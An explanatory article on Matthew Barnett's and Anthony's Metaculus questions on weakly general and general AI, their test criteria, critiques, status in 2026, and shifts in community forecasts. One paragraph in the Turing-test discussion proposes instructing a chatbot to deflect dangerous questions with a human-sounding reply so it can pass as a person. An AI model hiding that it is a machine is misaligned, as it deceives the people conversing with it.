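# Matthew Barnett, the Metaculus AGI questions and changing AI timelines, 2020 to 2023

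## The two Metaculus questions and what they ask

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do the broad range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one narrow job such as translating text or playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on a precise definition, but they still argue about when AGI will arrive. Since 2020, much of that argument has relied on two questions on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. The "weak question" is about the date on which someone first announces a "weakly general" AI system. The "general question" is about the first "general" AI system and sets harder tests.

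Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who works mostly on AI, wrote the general question but not the weak one. He has also posted other AI questions on Metaculus, including two about bets. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* is about Barnett's own bet with the economist Robin Hanson on whether "ems" (software copies of human brains) will come before AGI that engineers build from scratch.

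### How a Metaculus forecast works

To answer a question about a date, a Metaculus user uses sliders to draw a probability curve over the range of possible dates, and can redraw it at any time. The site combines everyone's curves into one, called the community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. People usually quote its median, the date with half the probability before it and half after.

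The median alone doesn't show how widely the forecast was spread. When 1,499 people had forecast on the general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a median of 4 April 2030. A quarter of the probability fell before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038, including 1.7% after the end of 2199. The middle half of the distribution spanned more than eleven years and extended much further after the median than before it.

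Users can see the community prediction while they make their own, so the individual forecasts are not independent. Commenters discussed this under *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jacob Pfau had seen many people forecast close to the median, and worried that this outweighs the few who know something and disagree. Pablo Stafforini pointed out that deferring is reasonable for someone who has little time and thinks the crowd knows better. Linch thought the best individual forecasters beat the crowd at the moment they make a forecast, but was less sure that they still do once time passes and the crowd takes in new information.

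Forecasting AGI only works if everyone is forecasting the same event. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* describes some people who think AGI will never exist and others who think Gato, a DeepMind system that handles many different tasks, is already an AGI. People in the two groups could expect the same things to happen over the next few years and still give very different dates for AGI. Metaculus deals with this through resolution criteria, written conditions that decide when and how a question is settled. They replace the disputed term with a list of things that someone can check. Forecasters are predicting when the conditions on those lists will be met, though critics doubt that either question's list captures general intelligence.

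### The weak question

Anthony (2020) opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, on 18 January 2020. The author may well be Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site, but Metaculus shows no surname to confirm it.

Anthony hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the wide range of forecasts found in expert surveys, according to the question's background text, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds would not be even until 2100 or later. Anthony asked users to forecast when a single system would pass all of four tests.

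**A Turing test.** In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019, offered a silver medal for a program that could pass a text-only version. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the program had to convince judges that the human was the AI. No program ever won the medal. Anthony's criterion is that a system "reliably pass" a test of the type that would win it, so a comparable test by another organiser would do. This was a sensible precaution, since Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, which depended on the medal itself, resolved as "ambiguous". The drawback of the looser wording is that it doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the number of judges. *On the Loebner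 Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail.

**Winograd schemas** are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same either way, so the solver needs to know something about trophies and suitcases. The system must score at least 90% on a robust set of these puzzles, such as the large collection WinoGrande, on which people also score 90% or more. Each puzzle has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right.

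The system must match the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a standard American college entrance exam. In 2016 that meant a score of 600, on a scale from 200 to 800. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, including any diagrams. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Without this limit, a system might score well mostly from memory. The training data can include other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from SAT questions.

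**Montezuma's Revenge** is an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and dodging traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error can play for a very long time without any sign of progress. The system must learn the game from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The limit applies to game time because a computer can run the game far faster than a person plays it. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, while researchers who train programs on Atari games have commonly allowed 200 million.

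Anthony required the system to be "unified", which rules out meeting the criteria with four specialised programs in one package. The program that solves an SAT problem should also be able to say how it got the answer, and the program that plays the game should be able to describe how the game is going. The question states that this is not an extra test of introspection, only a way to exclude a bundle of separate tools. It is not obvious, though, where a bundle ends and a single system begins. A chatbot that hands the Atari game to a separately trained player would presumably fail, but it is harder to judge one that writes its own game-playing program on the spot.

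The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system, or if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could pass the four tests, so nobody has to run the tests in public. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, a panel votes, made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks in good faith. The official date is the day on which the developers first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the panel rules much later. A system that a laboratory keeps secret does not count until somebody describes it.

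The question's label has changed from AGI to weakly general AI, but its tests have stayed the same. The criteria a commenter quoted under Linch's post in October 2020 defined "an artificial general intelligence", and in February 2021 Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) still described the question as being about the "first AGI". By March 2023, the title referred to *weakly* general AI and the text defined only an "AI system". The thresholds in the two versions match word for word. An early Metaculus forecast for "AGI" may therefore be a forecast for what the site now labels weakly general AI.

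### The general question

Barnett's question is listed as opening on 23 August 2020. It also sets four tests for a single system. A copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gives the tests in full under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

The Turing test here lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text, as in an ordinary messaging app. It must also be "adversarial", meaning that the judges are instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions, favour the human participants, and do their best to unmask the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

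In the second test, a system must autonomously assemble a model car from instructions that a person could read. The model is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 kit from about 2021, or an equivalent kit. The system must do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators", meaning the motors and mechanical hands that move the parts, so the developers can supply any robot they like, and the difficulty lies in controlling it. A single demonstration is again enough.

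The third is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. In the Manifold copy, a system needs an average of 90% across the subjects and at least 75% in every one of them. A system that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last would meet the first condition, with an average of 94%, but fail the second.

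The version of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* captured on 26 February 2026 no longer has that floor. Its only condition for MMLU is the 90% average, so the lopsided system would pass. This changes the event being forecast, though probably only slightly.

The last test is APPS, a collection of 10,000 introductory, interview and competition-level programming problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others. Barnett chose the interview level and required 90% "top-1 strict accuracy". "Strict" means that a program earns credit only if it passes every check for its problem, and "top-1" means that the system gets one attempt. Under the looser "top-k" scoring, a system produces k answers and the best one counts, which can greatly raise its score. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

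The rule about a unified system is nearly identical to the weak question's, with model assembly in place of the video game. A direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can resolve either question. A majority vote of Barnett and two experts Barnett chooses can also resolve this one, and whichever of the three comes first decides it. The weak question uses the vote only when there is a dispute.

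The question's listed opening date is 23 August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021. Barnett or the site's staff must therefore have written at least half of the criteria that people quote today after the question opened.

It is unknown whether Barnett wrote the general question because people were unhappy with the weak one, though a comment exchange under Linch's post suggests he may have. On 8 October 2020 the user matthew.vandermerwe complained there that the weak question's criteria were quite different from any standard idea of AGI, and wondered how many forecasters had read the fine print. Pfau agreed and replied that he had been helping with "Matt Barnett's new question", which was still open for feedback. Pfau clearly saw that question as relevant to the complaint, but he did not say which question he meant. Going by its listed date,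 the general question had already been open for more than six weeks. He could still have meant it if it was under revision or had launched after its listed date, either of which would fit the late arrival of MMLU and APPS. He could also have meant another question.

### The two side by side

| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Listed opening | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
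| Human standard | "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" | "completable by at least some humans" |
| Conversation | Turing test of Loebner Silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Exams | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% average on MMLU (earlier also 75% in each subject); 90% on interview-level APPS |
| Action | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model car |
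| Limits on practice | Fewer than ten SAT exams; under 100 hours of play | None |

The human standards in the two questions differ more than the phrasing suggests. One ordinary graduate could plausibly meet the weak question's requirements, given some patience with the Atari game. Probably nobody alive could meet all of Barnett's, because the "at least some humans" who can complete each part are different people. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would average roughly 90% on MMLU, while the ordinary online workers they tested scored about 35%.

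Even so, the general question has no equivalent of the weak question's 100-hour limit, which tests how fast a system learns rather than how much it knows. A system could in principle assemble the car, pass the exams and fool the judges, yet need 500 hours to get through Montezuma's Revenge. The general question would then resolve first, which the criteria allow but few forecasters expect.

The weak question is more likely to resolve while the general question stays open than the reverse. A system that passes every written test in both columns but cannot control a robot would resolve the weak question if it could also learn the Atari game in time and counted as unified. It would not resolve the general question, even if it scored 100% on MMLU and wrote better software than any human programmer, because it could not assemble the model car. Two people could agree about every future advance in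 software and still put the general question's date ten years apart because they disagree about robotics. Metaculus still listed the general question as unresolved in late 2026.

Barnett came to prefer a definition without the car. A comment evidently written by Barnett on the essay *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* gives thanks for the citation of the general question, but calls its criteria "out of date" and recommends a newer question as a clearer definition of AGI. The criteria in the comment match those of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which opened on 19 July 2022. Manifold's *AGI When?* also credits Barnett with a Metaculus question that sets out Turing test criteria.

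This newer question has much tighter wording and only one test, a conversation lasting at least two consecutive hours, with no physical task. The judges and human participants must all be experts on contemporary AI and how it fails, and they must all be trying to make the AI lose. The question also specifies what counts as passing, which the 2020 version did not. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI would pass if half of the judges rated it more human than just one of them.

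## Whether the criteria capture general intelligence

Barnett's 2022 question uses one conversation as its test, so it avoids most of the complaints about the two older lists. Some critics think an unimpressive system could pass all four tests, and others think a very powerful one could fail. Both can be right, because a list can omit important abilities and include unimportant ones.

### Passing the tests without being able to do most jobs

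In April 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned readers to interpret the weak question carefully. Its four tasks were "already almost solved", the commenter wrote, and a single system that solved them all would still not be enough to automate all human work. The post had partly conceded this in a footnote, which said that a forecasting question needs objective criteria, so some people would feel that these weren't quite what AGI usually means, but that a system that met them would still have immense implications.

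The commenter's "almost solved" was too generous. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human score on Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could only play Atari games. No single system came close on all four tests. The commenter's other claim doesn't depend on this, because even a system that passed all four would have shown only that it could chat, sit two exams and play a game.

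David Mathers made a more specific version of the argument in a 2024 discussion on the same forum. He could easily imagine an AI that beat every test and still couldn't replace most knowledge workers, because it couldn't handle long-running tasks. The tasks in both questions are short compared with most office work, where an employee may spend weeks on a project, keeping track of its purpose and noticing when something has gone wrong. The model car is a partial exception, since a large kit can take a hobbyist many hours, but the instructions break the work into small steps. Mathers also doubted that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) reveal much about competence at short tasks in the real world.

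80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, makes the same criticism of the general question in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its 2025 review of expert forecasts. The question's criteria don't test whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or have a new scientific insight. According to the review, a model could "easily" satisfy them and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research.

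This is logically correct, but it matters less than it did in 2024. Mathers was worried about a system that would pass the short tests first and learn to do long tasks much later. So far, progress has gone the other way. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that AI systems now complete programming tasks that take a week, but no robot has yet built the model car. If that order holds, the system that finally resolves the general question will probably be able to do long projects too, even though nobody will have tested it on one.

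Some people are betting on this criticism in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It will resolve "yes" if the general question is settled by a system that the market's creator would find it absurd to call AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether a fundamental limitation keeps the system from tasks such as running a company or developing new medicines, or whether it only lacks scale and resources. In April 2026 the market's probability of "yes" was 76%, but only a handful of people had traded, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

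### The model car and the Atari game

80,000 Hours also considers the general question too strict, because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. Building the model car could turn out to be harder than doing remote work or helping with scientific research. Mathers accepted that some reasonable definitions of AGI include manual work, but pointed out that a system able to automate all knowledge work would transform the economy even if it couldn't control a robot body. Forecasts of AI's economic effects that rely on the general question may therefore give dates that are too late.

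The Montezuma's Revenge requirement attracts a similar complaint. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post by whybyfire, tests Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen. The post says the weak question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, citing the generality of Agent57 and of GPT-3, an early large language model. It says the question remains open only because one system must learn the Atari game in under 100 hours. But GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate programs, neither of which could do the other's job, and Anthony wrote the "unified" rule to exclude such pairings.

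Defenders of the awkward tests usually argue that they keep out narrow systems. In the 2020 discussion under Linch's post, Jacob Pfau called the Montezuma's Revenge criterion "quite important" and thought the weak question would be far from AGI without it. The other three tests involve language or school mathematics, which a model can learn from enormous amounts of text. The game takes practice, and the rules allow little of it. The car test serves a similar purpose in the general question, because a program could pass the other tests there without handling physical objects.

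How well the defence works depends on what developers are allowed to do. In a later forum debate, a critic imagined someone training GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single neural network that used the same weights for every task and could discuss its answers and its progress in the game. It would count as unified, but the extra training wouldn't make it better at unrelated work. The critic's opponent replied that the tasks were chosen to be so different because a single system that could do them all, without special training for each, would be able to do many others. They added that nobody seemed to have built the contrived version.

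The critic's reading is more accurate, because the criteria exclude a bundle of separate programs but allow a developer to train one program specifically for the tests. Anthony's limits on SAT exams and hours of play make this harder, although, as the critic noted, a developer could first train the system on very similar games and save the 100 hours for the real one. Passing the tests is good evidence of generality as long as nobody trains a system specifically to pass them. A laboratory that wanted the publicity of announcing the first "AGI" could do so, which would make the evidence considerably weaker.

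### Tests that are hard to judge

The weak question's Turing test refers to a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to rely on archived web pages to determine what winning the silver medal involved, and those pages cover the contest only up to 2018. The last contest, in 2019, had a very different format, so the meaning of "of the type that would win" could depend on the year, and the panel might have to choose which meaning to use.

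The limit on SAT exams is harder to get around. Another participant in the 2024 discussion thought it very unlikely that the leading models had fewer than ten SAT exams in their training data, and doubted that the laboratories would want to share what they had trained on. Old exams and practice papers are all over the web, so a developer would have to filter them out and then convince outsiders that the filter had worked. Testing the model on an exam written after its training would deal with the worry about memorisation, but it wouldn't satisfy the condition as written, which is about the training data. A model could be much better at mathematics than any student and still fail on this technicality. The only practical way around it is probably a "confident credible statement" from the developers.

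A judge in a Turing test can also expose a mainstream chatbot, however intelligent it is, by asking how to make chemical weapons. The chatbot will reply with a stiff lecture about why it can't help, a point Mathers repeated from the comments on one of the questions. In theory this trick could still work after AGI arrives, because the questions require somebody to build a system that passes, even if OpenAI could easily build one if it wanted to.

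The trick is less powerful than it sounds, because most people can't explain how to make a chemical weapon either. A developer who wanted to pass could instruct the model to refuse with an answer like "no idea, why are you asking?", which sounds very human and breaks no safety rule. But companies have little commercial reason to build a chatbot that hides what it is, so the test measures their interest in passing as well as their models' ability.

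### What forecasters think they are forecasting

The criteria are of little use if forecasters ignore them. Mathers said it was unclear whether people were predicting the written criteria or their own idea of AGI. His opponent in the discussion was harsher and thought that Metaculus users who forecast from a general feeling about AGI were failing at the one thing the site is for.

Some people who cite the forecasts confuse meeting the question's criteria with having general intelligence. A report on climate change said Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042. When a reader asked how the criteria supported this, the report's author answered that this was what AGI meant, as far as the author knew, and that it seemed to be implied even though the criteria didn't state it. The reader objected that forecasters probably give quite a lot of weight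 to the exact criteria. The reader added that someone might think the gap between those criteria and the everyday meaning of AGI is very small, but that this would need a separate argument.

The mistake is common. Another forum user treated a Metaculus forecast for "fully general AI" as if it referred to transformative AI, the funder Open Philanthropy's term for AI with enormous effects on the world. A commenter pointed out that the Metaculus definition was considerably weaker, and the user admitted to not having read it carefully enough. The commenter mostly blamed forecasters and Metaculus, saying they should make sure that a question's headline matches its detailed criteria. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, somebody else asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in the new model. The answer was that the forecasts were about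 a particular list of tests.

It is less clear how often the forecasters themselves make this mistake. Pfau suspected in 2020 that most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its intent. Metaculus scores forecasts against the criteria, which gives forecasters a reason to read them, but the incentive is weak because the scores may not arrive until the 2030s.

Users have attached "key factors" to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, meaning developments they think would bring the date forward or push it back. In November 2026 the top factors included a war over Taiwan, the bursting of an AI investment bubble, export controls on chips and a solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend). None of them involved robots, although assembling the model Ferrari is arguably the hardest test left. The factors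 seem to have been chosen with AGI in general in mind more than the question's remaining tests. This is only a small piece of evidence that users ignored the criteria, because a war or a funding crash would slow down robotics as well.

If some forecasters follow the question's criteria and others follow its title, the community prediction mixes forecasts of two different events, and readers can't tell them apart using the median alone.

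### Where AI stands on each test in late 2026

Neither question appears to have resolved. Metaculus still listed the weak question as open in the second half of 2026.

| Question | Test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Loebner-type Turing test | Probably met in substance, never formally run |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Met in substance |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Met in ability; limit on training data unverified |
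| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | No known success under the rules |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No known success |
| General | Model car | Unmet |
| General | MMLU | Met on the 90% average |
| General | APPS, interview level | Probably met in substance, no clear public score |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the weak question's four tests as met, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain News. His count is reasonable as a judgement about ability. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the 600 Anthony gave as an example of the threshold. It also scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, just short of the required 90%, and its successors are much stronger. It is harder to tell whether the written conditions are met, because nobody outside the laboratories can check how many SAT exams were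 in the training data.

The evidence on the Turing test is good but comes from short conversations. In a 2025 study that a trader posted on Manifold, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the real person 73% of the time when researchers had told it to act human, more often than they picked the actual people. The conversations lasted five minutes, while the Manifold market requires at least two hours. A trader who had bet on an early date acknowledged this but still took the result as strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon. The short length matters less for the weak question, which sets no minimum, though a panel would still have to decide whether the study resembled a Loebner contest. Metaculus users were only moderately confident before the study. The community prediction for *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was 60% in December 2024, when the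 question was closed and awaiting resolution.

That leaves Montezuma's Revenge as the main condition keeping the weak question open. No developer seems to have announced a general-purpose system that explored all 24 rooms within the limit, but this may be partly because nobody has seriously tried. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reported that the model finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 24 hours and for $571. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, when testers let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep.

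A system that can do this might well manage Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s. But neither result settles the matter, since Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps and a model may already have read walkthroughs of a famous game like Portal. The official date is the day of the first public description, so a ruling in 2027 could put the arrival of "weakly general" AI in 2026. The event may therefore have already happened while the question is still open.

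The written exams in the general question are no longer much of an obstacle, because leading models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since 2024. The older rule of 75% in every subject would be harder to meet, partly because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, especially in virology, so a system can lose marks for correct answers. Developers now mostly use harder programming tests than APPS, so it is difficult to confirm that models reach the 90% Barnett required, but a model that can finish a week's programming should be able to solve interview problems.

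The two-hour conversation criterion is still unresolved. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for Barnett's newer question, about a long, informed Turing test, was May 2029. That test is stricter because all its judges must be experts on AI, so an AI could pass the version in the general question earlier.

The clearest gap is the car, since nobody appears to have demonstrated a robot assembling a 1:8 scale Ferrari. Robots have improved quickly, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who described the company's experiments with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 its model Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks, while people with a model's help took 181 minutes to finish them all and were about twice as effective as people without it. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, finished every task except repositioning a ball in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Assembling the car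 requires much finer control, because the robot has to pick up small parts, line them up and fasten them without breaking anything.

Barnett and two experts could also settle the general question by a vote, without waiting for a demonstration. Neither they nor Metaculus' staff seem to have said publicly whether any current system qualifies. Barnett came closest when he called the criteria "out of date", but he gave that as a reason to use a different question and did not say that any system had met the old criteria. Even a generous committee would have trouble ruling that a system qualifies, because none has been shown to assemble the model car that the question requires.

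## How the community forecasts moved

Until one of the questions resolves, nobody can score its forecasts, but there is a partial record of how the medians moved. They did not fall steadily. Much of the record survives only because people quoted the median in a blog post or comment on the day they looked.

### The weak question

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the median at 2050 in early 2020. A commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) gives a low point of 2032 in August 2020. Both figures are probably right, even though they are 18 years apart. Only about 20 people had forecast when the median was 2050, so a few new forecasts could move it a long way. OpenAI also released GPT-3 between the two dates, which may have persuaded some forecasters to choose earlier years.

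The median then rose to 2047 by October 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) describes it as drifting around the 2040s for about a year before it dropped to 2033 in April 2022. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022) reports repeated checks of the site that month. On 19 April the median moved from November 2032 at about 2 p.m. to 14 June 2032 before 5 p.m., so a date quoted to the day is much less precise than it looks.

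By 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, the median was "a little over two years" away, according to Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). Later readings come from Metaculus, including an August 2025 copy of its *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

| Date of reading | Median, weak question | Source |
|---|---|---|
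| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Comment under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Comment under Leong |
| Early April 2022 | about 2042 | Leong, from the size of the drop |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | New Savanna |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | Leong (2023) |
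| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony's question page |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

The forecast stopped getting earlier in 2023. In every reading from March 2023 to June 2026, the median date was about two years away, so it moved later as time passed.

### The general question

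The general question began with a much later forecast. 80,000 Hours reports that the median in 2020 was "50 years away", or around 2070. In 2022 the forecast swung widely. A LessWrong user recorded 28 June 2036 in July, 30 July 2043 in September and 13 March 2038 some time after that. An independent record from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, supports the last date. It gives a median of 2039 on 11 October 2022, when the question had 314 forecasters.

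| Date of reading | Median, general question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| July 2022 | 28 June 2036 | LessWrong comment |
| September 2022 | 30 July 2043 | LessWrong comment |
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | Leong (2023) |
| Early 2025 | about 2031 | 80,000 Hours, from the later rise |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
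| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Between March 2023 and June 2026 the median hardly changed overall. It then fell by more than two years within a few months.

Metaculus also seems to have shortened the range of dates. Forecasts once ran to 2199, but the chart in Longterm Wiki's copy from February 2026 ends in 2079. The median would stay the same if the site still counted the probability beyond the new limit, but it would move earlier if the site discarded that probability and scaled up the rest.

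The size of the shift would depend on how much probability lay beyond the limit. In October 2022, forecasters gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050 and 83% by 2100, so roughly a quarter of the probability lay after 2080. Discarding it would have moved the median from 2039 to about 2034. More recent forecasts put much less probability on distant dates, and with 8% after 2080, for example, the shift would be about seven months. The cut cannot explain the rise to 2033, because it could only have made the median earlier. It probably doesn't explain the fall in the second half of 2026 either, because in February the chart already ended in 2079.

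### Why the weak question dropped in April 2022

Three notable AI results came out in the two weeks before the drop. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better results from the same amount of computing. Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. One commenter under Leong's post suggested that the median had risen in 2021 because GPT-4 had not appeared, then fallen because people saw PaLM as its equivalent.

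Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the results justified such a large change. The forecast had gone from about twenty years away to about ten, yet he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He also suggested an information cascade, in which people copy each other's alarm instead of judging the evidence separately. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just published a very pessimistic post about humanity's chances.

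The number of forecasters was also growing. One commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days. Basil Halperin counted 354 in all, up from 284 a month earlier, and asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had simply joined them.

Whether 70 newcomers could have moved the median from 2042 to 2036 depends partly on how Metaculus weighted their forecasts. Suppose it averaged all 354 curves equally and the original 284 people kept their median of 2042. For the combined median to reach 2036, the equivalent of 177 forecasters' full probability would have to fall before that date. If the newcomers each put 70% there, they would supply 49 of the 177, and the original group would have to supply the other 128 by putting 45% before 2036. That would leave only 5% for the six years up to their own median, which is an odd shape for a forecast.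 If the newcomers' forecasts counted double because they were recent, the original group would need only 40%, which is believable.

New forecasters could therefore have caused most of the first drop without anyone changing their mind. But a brief panic should have faded, whereas the median kept falling and reached January 2029 by June. DeepMind's announcement of Gato in May coincided with another large fall. Most likely, the new models started the drop and the publicity around them made it larger. Working out how much each contributed would require the histories of individual forecasts.

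### The reversal and the straight line

The median on the general question also began to fall around this time, perhaps earlier. In the discussion under Leong's 2023 post, one commenter used code by Rylan Schaeffer to plot the question's past medians and fit a straight line. Another saw an upside-down V in the plot, with the median rising throughout 2021 and then dropping sharply. The drop seemed to start in December 2021, which was puzzling because Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 all came later.

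One person suggested that the turn in the forecasts came from chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which was starting to attract attention at the time. The same person thought the data were too noisy to identify the month of the turn, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021. The second answer is better, because a turn whose date is uncertain by a few months doesn't need an explanation from one particular month.

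In a straight-line fit to the whole period, the median moved earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that continued, the predicted date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards was steeper, at 16 years per year, which would make the two dates meet on 31 October 2023. The commenter who reported this admitted that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. Another commenter thought the data showed one steep change in early 2022, followed by a nearly flat stretch.

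Both dates passed without the question resolving. On 30 October 2025, three weeks after the slower line was supposed to reach the present, the median was in June 2033. The extrapolation predicted people's opinions, so even if correct, it would only have shown when forecasters would come to expect AGI immediately. It also assumed that they would keep revising in the same direction at the same speed, but anyone who expected those revisions could have made them all at once.

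### Predictable updating

Yudkowsky accused Metaculus of a similar failure. After the April 2022 drop, he described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and asked whether a forecast of what the site would predict three years later would be saner. When the median fell again in May, he said he hadn't changed his view, because people could have reached the conclusion without waiting for the news.

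Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared this to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession and claims credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs many forecasts registered in advance, with numerical probabilities and clear conditions for resolution. Even the Metaculus AGI question had ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, and Barnett proposed fixes. Yudkowsky had published no comparable forecasts, although he could have entered a probability curve on Metaculus in minutes. He had said his median seemed to be "well before 2050", but he avoided naming years, partly because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

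Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had called one estimate wrong, which doesn't require claiming to be better at forecasting in general. Yudkowsky said that the question about three years later was an implicit prediction of another fall, and that it had come true. A Metaculus user was unimpressed, and gave an 80% chance that the general question's median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both moves happened within months, which mainly showed that the forecast was volatile.

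Jotto999 was right that Yudkowsky hadn't earned credit as a forecaster, but whether Metaculus was updating predictably is a separate question. A coherent forecaster doesn't update predictably, meaning they cannot expect their probability of AGI *by a fixed date* to rise or fall on average. If they expect it to average 60% next year, they should give 60% now.

If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, their probability at the start of 2020 that it arrives by the end of 2033 is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51.2%. A year later, there is a 5% chance that AGI has arrived and their probability is 100%. There is a 95% chance that it hasn't, in which case thirteen years remain and their probability is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 48.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two cases contribute 5 and 46.2 percentage points, so the average is still 51.2%.

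The *median date* can still move in a predictable direction. In 2020 this forecaster's median falls in 2033, the fourteenth year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, the median falls in 2043. The forecaster has been coherent and has kept the same yearly chance, but the date is ten years later because ten years have passed.

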